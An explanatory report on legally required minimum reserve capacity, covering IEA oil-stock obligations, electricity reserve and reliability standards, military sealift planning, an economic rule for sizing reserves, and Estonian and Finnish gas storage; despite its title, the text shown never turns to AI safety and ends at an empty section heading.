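# Legal minimum levels of idle reserve capacity, and the case for applying them to AI safety work

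## What a legal minimum of idle capacity is, and why governments impose one

Countries that belong to the International Energy Agency (IEA), a forum of 32 oil-consuming states, must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their average daily net imports in the previous calendar year. A country whose net imports averaged one million barrels a day last year must therefore hold at least 90 million barrels this year. Net exporters have no obligation. The rule is meant to keep oil available when a war or an embargo cuts off supply, and a government whose stocks fall below the minimum is in breach of a treaty.

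The rule came out of the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Governments created the IEA in 1974, after the previous year's oil crisis, according to the agency's *Oil security and emergency response*. The founding treaty, now in force as the IEA's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), set the obligation at 60 days and committed members to reach 90. In November 1976 the IEA's Governing Board set a deadline of 1 January 1980 for the full 90 days. It suggested that members add about six days' imports a year, because a rush to fill tanks would have strained the oil market. The European Union has a similar rule, which the IEA's *Directive 2009/119 imposing an obligation on Member States to maintain minimum stocks* gives as 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater. According to Gaudiaut's *How long would countries' oil stocks last?* (2026), IEA members held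 more than 1.2 billion barrels of public reserves, and companies held roughly 600 million more under government obligation, when members agreed in March 2026 to release a record 400 million barrels during the war in Iran.

### The basic terms

Idle capacity, or standby capacity, means goods, equipment, production lines or trained people that someone keeps ready for an emergency and does not need for ordinary work. A floor is the minimum idle capacity that a law or other binding rule requires. A target is an amount the holder aims for but can miss without breaching a legal requirement.

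The IEA has had both a minimum and a target. Members had to hold 90 days of the previous year's oil imports, so the obligation shrank when their imports fell sharply after 1979. In response, the IEA's Governing Board kept the minimum but added a target in December 1982, agreeing that members "will make efforts" to hold 90 days of their average imports over the previous three years, if that came to more.

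In practice people often confuse legal minimums with targets. The United States stores emergency crude oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a set of salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana that Congress authorised in 1975. Eaton and Eckstein (1984), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, read the 1975 law as requiring at least 500 million barrels. *Energy Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes that figure as an initial target. Whatever the law's wording, the figure worked as a target in the early years, because the reserve held only about 250 million barrels in March 1982 and didn't reach 500 million until later in the decade.

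A buffer is capacity, above or within a requirement, that the holder may use in an emergency and must rebuild afterwards. A legal minimum that the holder could never use would be a bit absurd. Brennan (2003), in *Electricity Capacity Requirements*, asks why anyone would require capacity and then not use it.

Two more terms describe how good the capacity is. Readiness time is the longest delay allowed between the order to activate and useful output. The American reserve, when it is neither filling nor emptying, must be able to start within 13 days of notice. Availability is the probability that a unit works when called. A generator that starts on 19 calls out of 20 has an availability of 95 per cent. For oil, the equivalent problem is that pumps can't reach the bottom of the tank, so the IEA's formula deducts a flat 10 per cent. The country in the example above needs about 100 million barrels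 in its tanks to get credit for 90 million, ignoring smaller adjustments for refined products.

The examples so far have mostly been stocks, but a legal minimum can also cover means of production or people. Electricity market rules commonly require power companies to build and maintain more generating capacity than they expect to need, and a law can fix the size of a reserve army. In an emergency, a stock can be used almost at once, but it runs out, as a 90-day oil reserve would after 90 days of a total cutoff. A spare power station may take time to start, but it can run for as long as it has fuel and staff. Trained people can work on a problem that nobody planned for, if they are still in practice.

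The IEA's founding treaty let members meet their reserve obligation with oil stocks, standby oil production, or the ability to switch from oil to other fuels. The IEA (2011) described the last two as less viable, because members had little capacity to raise production quickly and less ability to switch fuels in power generation and transport. Members are therefore left to meet the obligation mostly with stocks.

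### Why private firms hold too little

Firms keep spare capacity even when no law requires it, so that they can serve customers whose usual supplier has let them down or be sure of meeting a contract. As Brennan points out, no law mandates extra seating in restaurants or a full range of shoe sizes in the stockroom. Anyone arguing for a legal minimum in oil or electricity therefore has to explain how those industries are different.

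Governments impose a minimum partly because price controls can make private storage unprofitable. Suppose a trader can buy a barrel for $70 and store it for a year for $10. Nine years out of ten the price stays at $70, and in the tenth a crisis raises it to $200. The stored barrel sells for $83 on average, which covers its $80 cost, so the trader stores it. If the government would cap the crisis price at $120, the average falls to $75 and the trader doesn't store the barrel. Even a 50% chance of a cap lowers the average to $79, which is less than the cost.

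Wright and Williams (1982), in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions*, formally modeled this problem. In their model, the problem arises because the government cannot rule out a future price ceiling. As Eaton and Eckstein explain the result, private owners who think price controls are possible expect to earn less from storage than society does, so they store too little. The worry was realistic at the time, since the United States was controlling the domestic price of crude when it set up its reserve. The argument is somewhat awkward because one government policy is making up for the damage from another, and a believable promise never to cap prices would be a better remedy. Wright and Williams assume that no government can make that promise, which seems right for fuel in a crisis.

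A shortage also hurts people who have no dealings with the firm that ran short. Electricity is the clearest case, because all the customers on a grid share the same wires and supply has to match demand from moment to moment. One supplier's failure can black out everyone, including the customers of suppliers who had planned well. Brennan calls this the blackout externality (an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction). A power company that buys a spare generator pays the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

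Some observers of the industry deny that this externality exists. They argue that if customers saw the true hourly price of power, they would cut back when it was scarce and the grid would stay up. Brennan agrees that the problem would disappear if customers cut back enough, but argues that eliminating all risk of blackouts is usually too expensive to be worthwhile. The remaining risk leaves some case for intervention, though that could mean subsidised metering just as well as a capacity floor.

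The wider losses are harder to pin down for oil. Eaton and Eckstein review earlier work by the economists Tolley and Wilman, who found that even the threat of an embargo justifies government stocks only if the embargo causes harm beyond the buyers and sellers of oil. Otherwise private owners, seeing the threat, would store the right amount themselves. The National Petroleum Council's *Petroleum Storage for National Security* (1975) assumed the harm was that broad. The council, an industry advisory body that professed a strong belief in free markets, recommended that the federal government own the entire reserve. It called this a difficult recommendation and justified it mainly on the grounds that the whole nation would benefit. It also cited the very large cost, which oil companies might otherwise have had to bear, so its advice wasn't disinterested.

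### Why annual budgets hold too little

Moving the reserve to a government department solves the trader's problem, but the reserve then competes for money every year with programmes that people are using. It looks like waste if there has been no emergency. Even after it has prevented a shortage, its manager can show a budget committee only that the tanks are less full.

The American record fits this fairly well. In 1985 the GAO noted a budget proposal to stop filling the reserve at 489 million barrels, just short of the 500 million in the 1975 law. From 2017 the inventory fell by about 300 million barrels, which the GAO attributes largely to sales ordered by Congress and then the large emergency release of 2022. Congress used the sales to raise money for other federal priorities. Meanwhile the pumps, wells and pipes aged. The Department of Energy found in 2014 that much of the equipment needed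 replacing, and it then worked on a $1.4 billion project to extend the life of the sites. In 2026 the auditors reported that investment was again failing to keep pace.

Neglect explains only part of this. The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020, and a country that imports less may reasonably store less. But the GAO complains that nobody has decided how much less. The department last completed a long-term review in 2016, and Congress has set no target size. As a net exporter, the country is also exempt from the IEA's 90-day obligation, so its reserve currently has no required minimum.

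A legal minimum stays in force until someone openly persuades a legislature to change it, whereas a budget line lapses every year unless someone defends it again. The law also gives auditors a number to check against, and gives whoever must build the tanks some reason to think the obligation will outlast the next budget. The clearest American example is the rate at which the government filled its oil reserve. In late 1978, with the oil market tight because of the crisis in Iran, the Carter administration postponed purchases for the reserve. Eaton and Eckstein give the average rate as 67,000 barrels a day in 1979 and 44,000 in 1980. In 1980 Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which required the president to buy at least 100,000 barrels a day, and the rate for 1981 was 256,000. The oil market had also slackened by then, so the law doesn't explain the whole increase.

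A legal minimum also has to be enforced. The GAO found in 1985 that several IEA members had been below 90 days for two years or longer, though most members were above it and five regularly kept more than 150 days. The treaty's provision for checking reserves leads to a review by a standing committee and then to recommendations. Legislatures can also pass exceptions to the minimums they set.

### The objection that public stocks displace private ones

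The main economic objection is that the government may be paying for storage it would otherwise have got for free. In the earlier example of the trader with the $70 barrel and no price cap, a government stock large enough to hold the crisis price to $150 lowers the trader's average sale price from $83 to $78. Storing no longer pays, so the public barrel replaces a private one. Wright and Williams insist that public intervention is justified only if something already distorts the private market. In their model, what the government should store depends on how private owners respond to what it does and to what they expect it to do.

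When owners expect price ceilings, they hold too little stock to begin with, and Wright and Williams find in the same paper that public storage can substantially reduce the harm. In that case, displacing some private storage reduces the value of a public stock but does not eliminate it.

Department of Energy figures reprinted by Eaton and Eckstein allow a rough estimate of how much public oil stocks displace private ones. Between the end of 1977 and the end of 1981, the government's reserve grew from 7 million to 230 million barrels, while all other US petroleum stocks fell from about 1,305 million to 1,254 million. Other stocks therefore fell by less than a quarter of a barrel for each barrel added to the reserve. But commercial stocks dropped by another 100 million barrels in the next three months, raising the ratio above a half, and Americans were using less oil by then anyway. The figures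 are too noisy to show much more than that displacement was incomplete. *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry*, which links a model of company stocks to models of the oil market and the US economy, also suggests that public stocks are effective. In its simulations, companies do not simply absorb the oil that the government releases. This is somewhat reassuring about how companies behave during a crisis, but less so about whether they run down their stocks in the calm years before one.

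A floor on total stocks handles displacement differently from a government stockpile, because the IEA rule counts both company and government oil. Once a country is down to 90 days, someone has to replace any barrel that a private owner sells off. There is no such protection above the floor, and members have often been well above it. In 1987 their combined stocks exceeded 160 days of imports. Eaton and Eckstein note that when the original 60-day pledge was made, private storage was already enough to meet it in every participating country, so the pledge initially required no extra storage.

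A powerful seller can also react to a government reserve, as private owners do. Eaton and Eckstein model the United States buying oil from a single dominant seller, the OPEC cartel. A government stock can lower the later price, which no small trader would bother to do because the gain goes to every buyer. But OPEC can anticipate the stockpiling and charge more at the start, and in three of the model's examples the reserve leaves the United States worse off than having none. This effect depends on a powerful seller, so it matters for oil and much less for goods such as spare generators.

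### When a floor makes sense

A legal minimum makes sense only when demand for the capacity is rare and sudden, the capacity is slow to build, a shortage harms people besides the holder, and someone can measure how much capacity is held.

If demand came often, ordinary customers would pay for the capacity and it wouldn't be idle. If demand came with long warning, or if capacity were quick to build, a government could wait. It can't wait with oil. The American reserve can release crude about six times faster than it can take it in, and the pause in purchases in 1978 shows that filling a reserve does most harm to the market just when the reserve looks most useful. The condition that shortages be costly excludes restaurants and shoe shops, because a diner who can't get a table can go somewhere else with little harm done.

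Measurement gets the least attention and causes much of the trouble. Brennan warns that if a rule pays for whatever it costs to bring reserve capacity online, suppliers can meet it with anything that is cheap to build, "down to hamsters in wheels". Even oil reserves are hard to measure, because some of the oil in the tanks is needed for daily operations. By Eaton and Eckstein's figures, the American oil industry of the early 1980s needed about a billion barrels just to keep operating. That was roughly 60 days of national consumption but some 150 days of imports, since imports covered only about 40 per cent of consumption. Even after the 10 per cent deduction, the country could have met a 90-day floor entirely with oil it could not spare. In 1981 the GAO objected that the IEA's system gave a misleading picture of emergency stocks. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1989) reported that 3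 of the 18 net importers were below 90 days, and that many of the members that technically complied lacked 90 days of oil they could get at.

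## How to set the minimum level

Governments and regulators usually set the minimum in one of four ways. They require enough for a set number of days of normal use, as the IEA does with its 90 days of imports; they require enough to cover the largest single failure the system must survive; they decide how often they will accept a shortage; or they write an emergency plan and add up what it needs. A fifth, more explicitly economic method compares the yearly cost of one more unit with the loss it would prevent. European electricity regulators already use a version of this method.

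### Days of use

In September 2026, with the war in Iran disrupting oil exports from the Gulf, Greece set a minimum for the everyday commercial stocks of its fuel trading companies. The Greek news site Dnews reports that each company must hold at least 5/365 of what it sold on the domestic market in the previous year. A company that sold 365,000 tonnes of diesel must keep 5,000 tonnes. The minimum applies separately to each product category and trading licence. If the company also has to hold emergency stocks, inspectors subtract those first so that the same tonne can't count twice.

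An auditor can check a rule like this with sales records and a reading of the tanks. Each company's obligation is proportional to its sales, so it grows with the business. The weakness is that the formula doesn't account for emergencies. Five days of stock will cover a total cutoff for five days, or a one-fifth cut in supply for 25 days, and whether that is enough depends on how long disruptions last and how much damage they do.

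The base period affects how many days of demand the reserve covers. If a company sells all its heating oil in the colder half of the year, a reserve of 5/365 of its annual sales covers only two and a half days of winter demand. Some governments use a shorter base. The International Energy Agency's *Decree establishing framework for fuel production, import, export and refining* describes a rule requiring importers to hold 25 days of their average domestic sales over the previous six months. A six-month base follows a growing market more closely, but for a seasonal fuel it makes the obligation smallest at the end of the low season, just before demand rises.

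### The largest single failure

When a big generator trips, a grid operator has minutes to replace the lost power, so the minimum reserve should depend on how much power could be lost at once. In North America, operators must follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* requires each operator to identify its "most severe single contingency", the largest loss that one failure could cause, and to prepare at least that much reserve. The operator must review the procedure every year and restore the reserve within a set period after using it.

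In the western states and provinces, the regional body WECC adds a second test. The reserve must equal the largest single loss or 3 per cent of load plus 3 per cent of generation, whichever is greater. Suppose an operator's largest unit produces 1,200 megawatts (MW). If load and generation are both 10,000 MW, the percentages add up to 600 MW, so the operator has to hold 1,200 MW. If both are 30,000 MW, it has to hold 1,800 MW. California is large enough that its minimum is generally 6 per cent of load, according to California ISO's *Maintaining operating reserves* (2023). Plants that aren't already running count only if they can respond within 10 minutes.

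This method is attractive because nobody has to estimate a probability. The output of the largest generator on the system is known, so a finance ministry can't easily argue for a lower figure. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the reserve, and one very large new plant can raise the requirement for everybody else on the grid.

The rule also requires reserves for only one failure. NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance* (2013) says that larger events are unlikely but do happen, and that the standard isn't intended to cover them. If several losses together exceed the largest single contingency, the standard excuses the operator from the normal recovery requirement. FERC, the American energy regulator, approved this approach but ordered NERC to study the risks from larger losses.

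### A tolerated frequency of shortage

For capacity that takes years to build, planners more often start from how frequently demand may exceed supply. The traditional North American limit is one day in ten years. Frayer, Chung and colleagues (2023), consultants who advised the Texas utility regulator, separate the metric, the way of measuring reliability, from the standard, the number the regulator picks. In Britain the metric is loss of load expectation, the long-run average number of hours a year in which supply falls short. *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* (UK Government, 2014) sets the standard at three hours.

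Other countries tolerate different amounts. Belgian grid operator Elia's *Adequacy & Flexibility Study 2026-2036* (2024) lists 2.77 hours for Germany, 3 for Belgium, 9 for Estonia and 15 for Czechia. The Taiwanese government aims to keep blackouts below 0.365 day a year, or just under nine hours. Taipower's *Illustration of Reserve Margin* explains that the government pursues this aim by setting a reserve margin of 15 per cent, which means capacity should exceed demand by at least 15 per cent.

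A margin is easy to check, but the same margin can give very different protection. Suppose two grids each have demand of 100 MW and capacity of 115 MW. Every generator works 95 per cent of the time, and failures are independent. One grid has ten generators of 11.5 MW and falls short whenever two or more are out, which is about 9 per cent of the time. The other has 115 generators of 1 MW and falls short only when at least 16 are out, which is far less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The UK Government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) rejected a margin as the British standard because a margin, even after adjustment for breakdowns, describes the average surplus and not how far supply may vary around it, and more wind power means more variation.

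Counting hours ignores the size of a shortage, so an hour in which the grid is 1 per cent short counts the same as one in which it is 30 per cent short. LCP Delta and Frontier Economics' *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*, a study for the British government, warns that a limit of three hours of expected shortage may not capture the new risks of a fully decarbonised system. One alternative is to limit expected unserved energy, which combines the likelihood of a shortage with its size.

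A more basic objection is that regulators shouldn't set the number at all. In *Maintaining Generation Adequacy in a Restructuring U.S. Electricity Industry*, Hirst and Hadley (1999) modelled a competitive power market and found that the best margin depended on fuel prices, the mix of plants and how customers responded to prices. They argued that because these are hard to predict, a mandated margin might well be too high. They expected such requirements to disappear as customers learned to respond to hourly prices. That was too optimistic, at least for Britain, which wrote a reliability standard into law 15 years later. But their point that the best margin depends on unpredictable inputs still holds, and it applies to any fixed number.

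### A planning scenario

The United States keeps cargo ships in reserve to carry an army's vehicles overseas. Major wars are too rare to give a useful estimate of their frequency, so planners choose which wars to prepare for, list the forces that would go, and add up the deck space they would need. In the 1990s, planners assumed two nearly simultaneous regional wars, as far apart as Korea and Southwest Asia. The U.S. Navy's *Sealift That the Nation Needs* gives the requirement as 15.3 million square feet, or about 1.4 square kilometres, and reports that studies between 1992 and 2013 consistently reached that figure. The Department of Defense used it again in its estimates for 2023, with another 3.9 million square feet to come from commercial and allied ships.

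This number comes from a study, so it is more a target than a floor, as this report uses those terms. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reports that the Navy, in its strategy, identified a capacity gap in the years before new ships could enter service.

A scenario ties the reserve to a specific task, and it works for emergencies that have never happened. It also gives critics something concrete to dispute, such as whether it is sensible to plan for two wars at once. But the choice of scenario largely determines the answer. GAO's *Mobility Requirements* objected in 1993 that different assumptions could change the recommended fleet, and that the Department of Defense had not run the new analyses GAO requested. The 15.3 million figure held steady over those three decades even though American defence strategy changed a good deal. It is hard to tell whether the estimate is unusually robust or the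 planners knew roughly what answer to expect.

### The economic rule

In all four methods, someone chooses a number (five days, three hours, two wars) without asking what the last unit in the reserve is worth. The economic rule starts from the value of that unit. Let h be the yearly cost of holding one unit, p the chance of an emergency in any year, and b the loss for each unit missing in an emergency. Suppose the reserve already holds S units and someone proposes adding another.

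The extra unit costs h every year. It prevents a loss of b only if there is an emergency and the need turns out to be greater than S. Its expected yearly benefit is therefore p × b × P(need > S), where P(need > S) is the chance, given an emergency, that the existing stock is too small. That chance falls as the reserve grows, so the benefit of each further unit falls too. It pays to keep adding units until benefit and cost are equal, which happens when

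P(need > S) = h/(pb).

Suppose each reserve unit costs $100,000 a year to hold, the yearly chance of an emergency is 2 per cent, and each missing unit would cause a loss of $20 million. Then pb is $400,000 and h/(pb) is 0.25, so the reserve should be large enough for 75 per cent of emergencies. If it covered only 60 per cent, another unit would prevent an expected $160,000 of losses a year and would be worth buying. If it covered 90 per cent, another unit would prevent only $40,000 and would not be.

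The best reserve runs out in a quarter of emergencies, which many people find uncomfortable. Covering that quarter too would mean paying for units that almost never prevent anything, and the same money could protect people from something else.

The British government derived its three hours in the same way. In its 2013 methodology, one more megawatt of generating capacity cost £47,180 a year, and customers lost £16,950 for each megawatt-hour they went without. An extra megawatt helps only when the grid is short, and it then supplies one megawatt-hour every hour. It therefore pays for itself if the grid is short for at least 47,180/16,950 = 2.78 hours a year. EU law now uses this formula for national standards, as Elia sets out. *Calculation of a single Value of Lost Load within the SEM*, by the SEM Committee, applies it to the Irish market. It subtracts the extra plant's running cost from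 the loss to customers and gets 115,990/(17,909 − 179), or 6.5 hours, compared with an older standard of 8. *The integration of variable generation and storage into electricity capacity markets* (Zachary, Wilson and Dent, 2019) extends the theory to wind power and batteries and finds that a reliability standard can still express the best amount of capacity. A probability standard can thus give the same reserve as the economic rule, if someone has chosen the probability by comparing costs.

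The hard part is estimating b. The British figure came from a survey in which households and small businesses made choices about hypothetical power cuts. People asked for more money to accept a cut than they would pay to avoid one, a common result in such surveys, and the government used the higher figures. The best standard ranged from 0.9 to 6.4 hours, depending on whose losses the government counted and what a new plant cost, so the three hours in the law are much less precise than the formula makes them look.

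An existing minimum may be easier to judge by using the rule in reverse to find the loss that would justify it. Suppose a law requires enough stock for 95 per cent of emergencies, with the same holding cost and the same 2 per cent chance of an emergency. The requirement is worthwhile only if each missing unit would cost at least $100,000/(0.02 × 0.05), or $100 million. If the minimum's supporters can't defend a loss of that size, either the minimum is too high or they think emergencies are more likely than 2 per cent.

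The rule treats every missing unit as equally harmful. In a real shortage, officials ration by cutting the least important uses first, so the harm per missing unit rises as the shortage grows. A planner who estimates b, the harm per missing unit, from a mild shortage will hold too little reserve if severe ones are possible.

### When the probability is a guess

Estimates of p for rare emergencies can easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. To see how such an error affects the answer, suppose that h and b stay the same and that an emergency is equally likely to require any number of units up to 100.

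| Yearly chance of an emergency | h/(pb) | Units to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 75 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 90 |
| 20% | 0.025 | about 98 |

A ratio above 1 means that even the first unit isn't worth its cost. Here the break-even point, h/b, is a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent. The minimum level is very sensitive to p just above that point and much less so higher up. Doubling p from 1 to 2 per cent adds 25 units, while quadrupling it from 5 to 20 per cent adds only about 8. A designer should therefore first find out whether p is clearly above h/b, and worry less about its exact value once it is.

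If someone must choose a number for p anyway, the right one is the average of the possible values, because the expected benefit of a unit is proportional to p. Suppose 0.2, 2 and 20 per cent are equally plausible. The average is 7.4 per cent, and the reserve should hold about 93 units, well above the 75 for the middle estimate. Uncertainty about p increases the reserve in this case because the high estimate accounts for most of the average. This also gives anyone who wants a bigger reserve a reason to argue for a very high worst-case estimate.

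British planners use a method called least-worst regret, which needs no probabilities for the scenarios. For each possible amount of capacity, they work out how much worse it would turn out than the best choice in each scenario, then pick the amount for which the largest of these differences is smallest. With the numbers above, the method gives about 80 units. That would be too many if the chance were 0.2 per cent and too few if it were 20 per cent, and either error would cost about $6 million a year. The method is harder to manipulate by adjusting probabilities, but the most extreme scenarios on the list still determine the result.

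Britain also shows how practice can drift from a legal standard. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), an independent review of the grid operator's calculations, finds that since 2014 the operator and ministers have bought more security than the three-hour standard requires, mainly because they apply least-worst regret on top of it. For 2027/28, the operator's recommendation of 5.0 gigawatts (GW) includes a further "risk premium" of 0.4 GW, which it added to stay as cautious as in earlier years.

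The cost and loss figures behind the standard are more than ten years old, and most new power stations have become much more expensive since. On its own, a higher cost of capacity would justify tolerating more hours of shortage. British law also counts a shortage from the moment the operator has to take emergency measures, such as asking generators for maximum output, but the survey priced actual disconnections, which probably overstates b.

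The panel notes that the operator has a reason to err on the high side, because it would suffer some of the embarrassment of a blackout but pays none of the cost of surplus capacity. The panel found no evidence that the operator had substantially exploited its position, and three reviews of the capacity market have described the results as cost-effective. Still, a law that fixes a minimum should probably set a date for updating the inputs and assign the update to someone who is accountable for both the cost and any shortage.

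### Counting units that work

The economic rule gives the number of units that must work in an emergency, but the number to own is larger because some units will be unavailable. Hirst and Hadley put the availability of American generators at 70 to 95 per cent, and equipment that sits idle for years may have lower availability.

Suppose an emergency needs 20 working units and each has an availability of 0.8. Holding 20/0.8 = 25 units provides 20 working ones on average, but the actual number will often be lower. If units fail independently, the chance that exactly k out of n work is C(n,k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k units from n. Adding this up for every k from 20 to n gives the chance of having enough.

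A planner who owns 25 units has only a 62 per cent chance that at least 20 of them work. The chance is 91 per cent with 28 units and just over 95 per cent with 29, so a planner who wants 95 per cent confidence has to own 29. If the law required only 20 owned units, a planner who owned exactly 20 would have about a 1 per cent chance that all of them worked.

A large reserve needs a proportionally smaller allowance, because chance variations tend to even out. If the emergency needs 200 units, the calculation based on averages gives 250, and about 263 are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

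Part of the allowance for outages can be built into the rule for counting capacity. The British capacity market multiplies each plant's capacity by a "de-rating factor" that reflects its expected availability, so a 500 MW plant with a factor of 0.9 counts as 450 MW. This gives owners some credit for reliability, but it corrects only for average availability, so planners still need a margin on top. The factors can also be too generous. The British panel complains that the method for conventional plants doesn't properly allow for long winter outages, and the operator assumes in its forecast that about 3.5 GW of capacity will fail to deliver for reasons it can't yet identify.

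### When units fail together

The figure of 29 is valid only if the units fail independently. Units often fail together because they share a depot, a fuel supplier, a design flaw or a maintenance contractor. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

Suppose a shared fault has a one in ten chance of disabling the entire reserve, and otherwise each unit works with probability 8/9. Each unit's availability is still 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, so an inspector who tested units one at a time, on different days, would see no difference. But the chance of having 20 working units can never exceed 90 per cent, whether the government owns 29 of them or 2,900, because extra units of the same kind are exposed to the same fault.

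On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Britain, causing a routine fault that the system cleared quickly. *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator Ofgem, describes what followed. Many small generators on local networks disconnected automatically, and the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas-fired power station developed technical problems at almost the same moment. These first losses came to 1,131 MW, but the grid operator, ESO, was holding only the 1,000 MW of automatic backup that the rules required to cover the loss of the largest single source. The grid's frequency then fell so fast that another 350 MW of small generators switched themselves off for protection. To prevent a wider collapse, automatic equipment cut off over a million customers. The system was back within 45 minutes.

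ESO called part of this sequence extremely rare and unexpected. Because one lightning strike can disturb two large power stations, multiplying their separate failure rates would wrongly make their simultaneous loss look almost impossible. The operator had held the required reserve, but it wasn't enough. Ofgem found no breach by the operator that had contributed to the outage, and it recommended a review of the standard.

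A designer can deal with some of this by treating everything that could fail together as one unit. If ten standby generators draw on one fuel tank, the largest single failure is the loss of all ten. The minimum can require that enough capacity remains after the largest such group fails, or limit how much of the reserve may depend on any one site or supplier. This costs more than buying in bulk from a single supplier, and it protects only against the shared causes of failure that someone has thought of.

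### Measuring the unit that people will need

A reserve can meet its minimum and still hold the wrong thing. Stored crude oil is little help to a country short of diesel if its refineries have shut or are already running at full capacity. The Greek rule avoids this because the company in the earlier example can't cover its 5,000 tonnes of diesel with petrol. The GAO raised the same issue about military transport in 1993. Aircraft and ships generally carry different cargo, so the Pentagon could not simply make up for missing ships with more planes. Counting ships would also be a poor measure because an army's movement is limited by the deck space its vehicles can drive onto, so the Navy sets its requirement in square feet.

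Dividing a reserve into narrower categories increases the number of units needed. Ten separate reserves, each of which must supply 20 working units with 95 per cent confidence, need 290 units in all, compared with about 263 for one reserve of interchangeable units. Separate reserves make sense when one kind of unit can't do the work of another, but otherwise they waste money.

Duration is easier to miss. The dams of the American Northwest long had enough turbines to meet the highest hourly demand, but not enough stored water to run them hard for long periods. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Operating and Planning Reserves* therefore calculates one margin for capacity, the power available at a given moment, and another for energy, the amount available over time. The council's charts show the region's wind farms producing almost nothing for nearly two weeks in January 2009.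 A reserve that could start within 10 minutes but ran out after a day would have passed a capacity test but been of little use for most of those two weeks.

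## Who should hold the reserve and who should pay

Once a law fixes the size of a reserve, someone has to buy it, store it, report on it and absorb the loss if its price falls. Someone also has to rotate the stock, which means using or selling old supplies and replacing them before they expire. Governments divide these jobs in four main ways. They can own the reserve, require firms to hold it, set up a central agency that holds it and charges the industry a levy, or sign contracts with private suppliers. These contracts often include an availability payment, a fee for being ready whether or not the buyer uses the capacity.

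| Arrangement | Who buys | Who stores and rotates | Who reports | Who bears a fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The government | The government, or a storage company it hires | The reserve's manager | Taxpayers |
| Duty on firms | Each firm | Each firm, through its ordinary business | Each firm | The firm, and its customers if it can raise prices |
| Central agency | The agency, usually with loans | The agency, often in rented tanks | The agency | Whoever pays the levy |
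| Contract | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier, unless the contract shifts the risk |

Few countries use only one method of holding reserves. Finland requires firms to store fuel, keeps state stocks, and pays some companies to hold extra materials.

### State ownership

Estonia has no underground gas storage. In 2023 it arranged to buy 1 terawatt-hour (TWh) of gas, about 30 per cent of a year's use, as a national reserve, which it keeps in Latvia. The figures come from the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi tuontipolttoaineiden velvoitevarastoinnista annetun lain väliaikaisesta muuttamisesta* (2026), a fuel storage bill that also describes what other countries have done.

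State ownership gives the government the most control. The government knows where the gas is and can order its use without first working out which company owns it. Companies cannot evade the duty to hold the reserve because it does not fall on them. Governments can also usually borrow more cheaply than companies.

In return, taxpayers carry the whole price risk. If the price of gas falls by €10 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a reserve of 1 TWh loses €10 million in value. Rotating the stock is also awkward for a government, which has no regular customers for ageing diesel or medicines. This matters less for gas, which doesn't spoil.

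### A duty on firms: Finnish gas

A Finnish law from 1994 requires firms to hold stocks of coal, crude oil, oil products and natural gas at their own expense. The National Emergency Supply Agency supervises these compulsory stocks and also manages state stocks, which help the country meet a target of at least five months' energy needs in a crisis.

The gas part of the law grew after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The EU told countries with underground gas stores to fill them before winter. Countries without such stores generally have to arrange storage elsewhere for at least 15 per cent of their average yearly use over the previous five years. Finland averaged 18.3 TWh from 2020 to 2024, so its share was about 2.75 TWh. At the late July 2025 price of about €37 per MWh, it was worth €102 million. Existing compulsory stocks covered about 1 TWh, leaving 1.75 TWh, worth €65 million.

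These sums are the value of the gas, which firms can later burn or sell, so the yearly cost is normally much lower. Storage in Latvia costs about €1 per MWh, or €1.4 million to €1.8 million for the whole country. The supply agency divides the duty among about 50 large gas users and retailers in proportion to their use and sales. An average firm therefore has to store 2 per cent of the total, or 55,000 MWh worth about €2 million, minus whatever its older compulsory stock covers.

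The bigger risk is that the price of gas falls before a firm sells it. In the first ten months of 2025, the price ranged from about €31 to €53 per MWh. If the average firm had bought all its gas at the top of that range and sold it at the bottom, it would have lost €1.2 million, compared with a storage bill of about €55,000. Few firms would be that unlucky. In a normal year gas is cheaper in summer than in winter, so storing it is profitable, and the government expects firms to meet the duty largely for commercial reasons. But the duty changes what firms do in the years when storing gas loses money, so it costs most in those years.

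EU law would have let Finland compensate firms for costs they couldn't recover, funded by a levy if necessary. The government decided against this, citing the general Finnish rule that firms pay for their own compulsory stocks, and support for a market-based approach from the companies and trade associations it had consulted in 2022.

The five-year average is also a problem for firms that have been giving up gas. Finland used only about 12 TWh in 2025. Once 2025 replaces 2020 in the calculation, the average falls to roughly 15.6 TWh, and 15 per cent of that is almost a fifth of the country's current annual use. The forest industry asked for a three-year average, which would have reflected the decline sooner, but the government kept the five-year one. A firm that stops using gas altogether has no duty. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill wanted future rules to avoid needless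 costs for firms that can use other fuels, according to Eduskunta's *Betänkande EkUB 4/2026 rd* (2026).

The Finnish government has less control over this gas than Estonia has over its own. Once a firm has met the duty in the autumn, it may use the gas until 30 April, according to the text that parliament adopted (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 14/2026 vp*, 2026). A firm could therefore fill its share in October and burn it before the coldest months. It can also have another company store the gas for it, if the agency approves and the firm can prove a binding right to the volume.

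Gas stored far from its users can be cut off from them, whoever owns it. Damage closed the pipeline between Finland and Estonia in October 2023, and for the next seven months gas reached the Finnish network only through two terminals for liquefied gas. Gas stored in Latvia was therefore of little direct use to Finland. The law partly deals with this problem by letting firms count compulsory stocks of substitute fuels, such as oil, towards the 15 per cent.

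### What the 2026 extension costs

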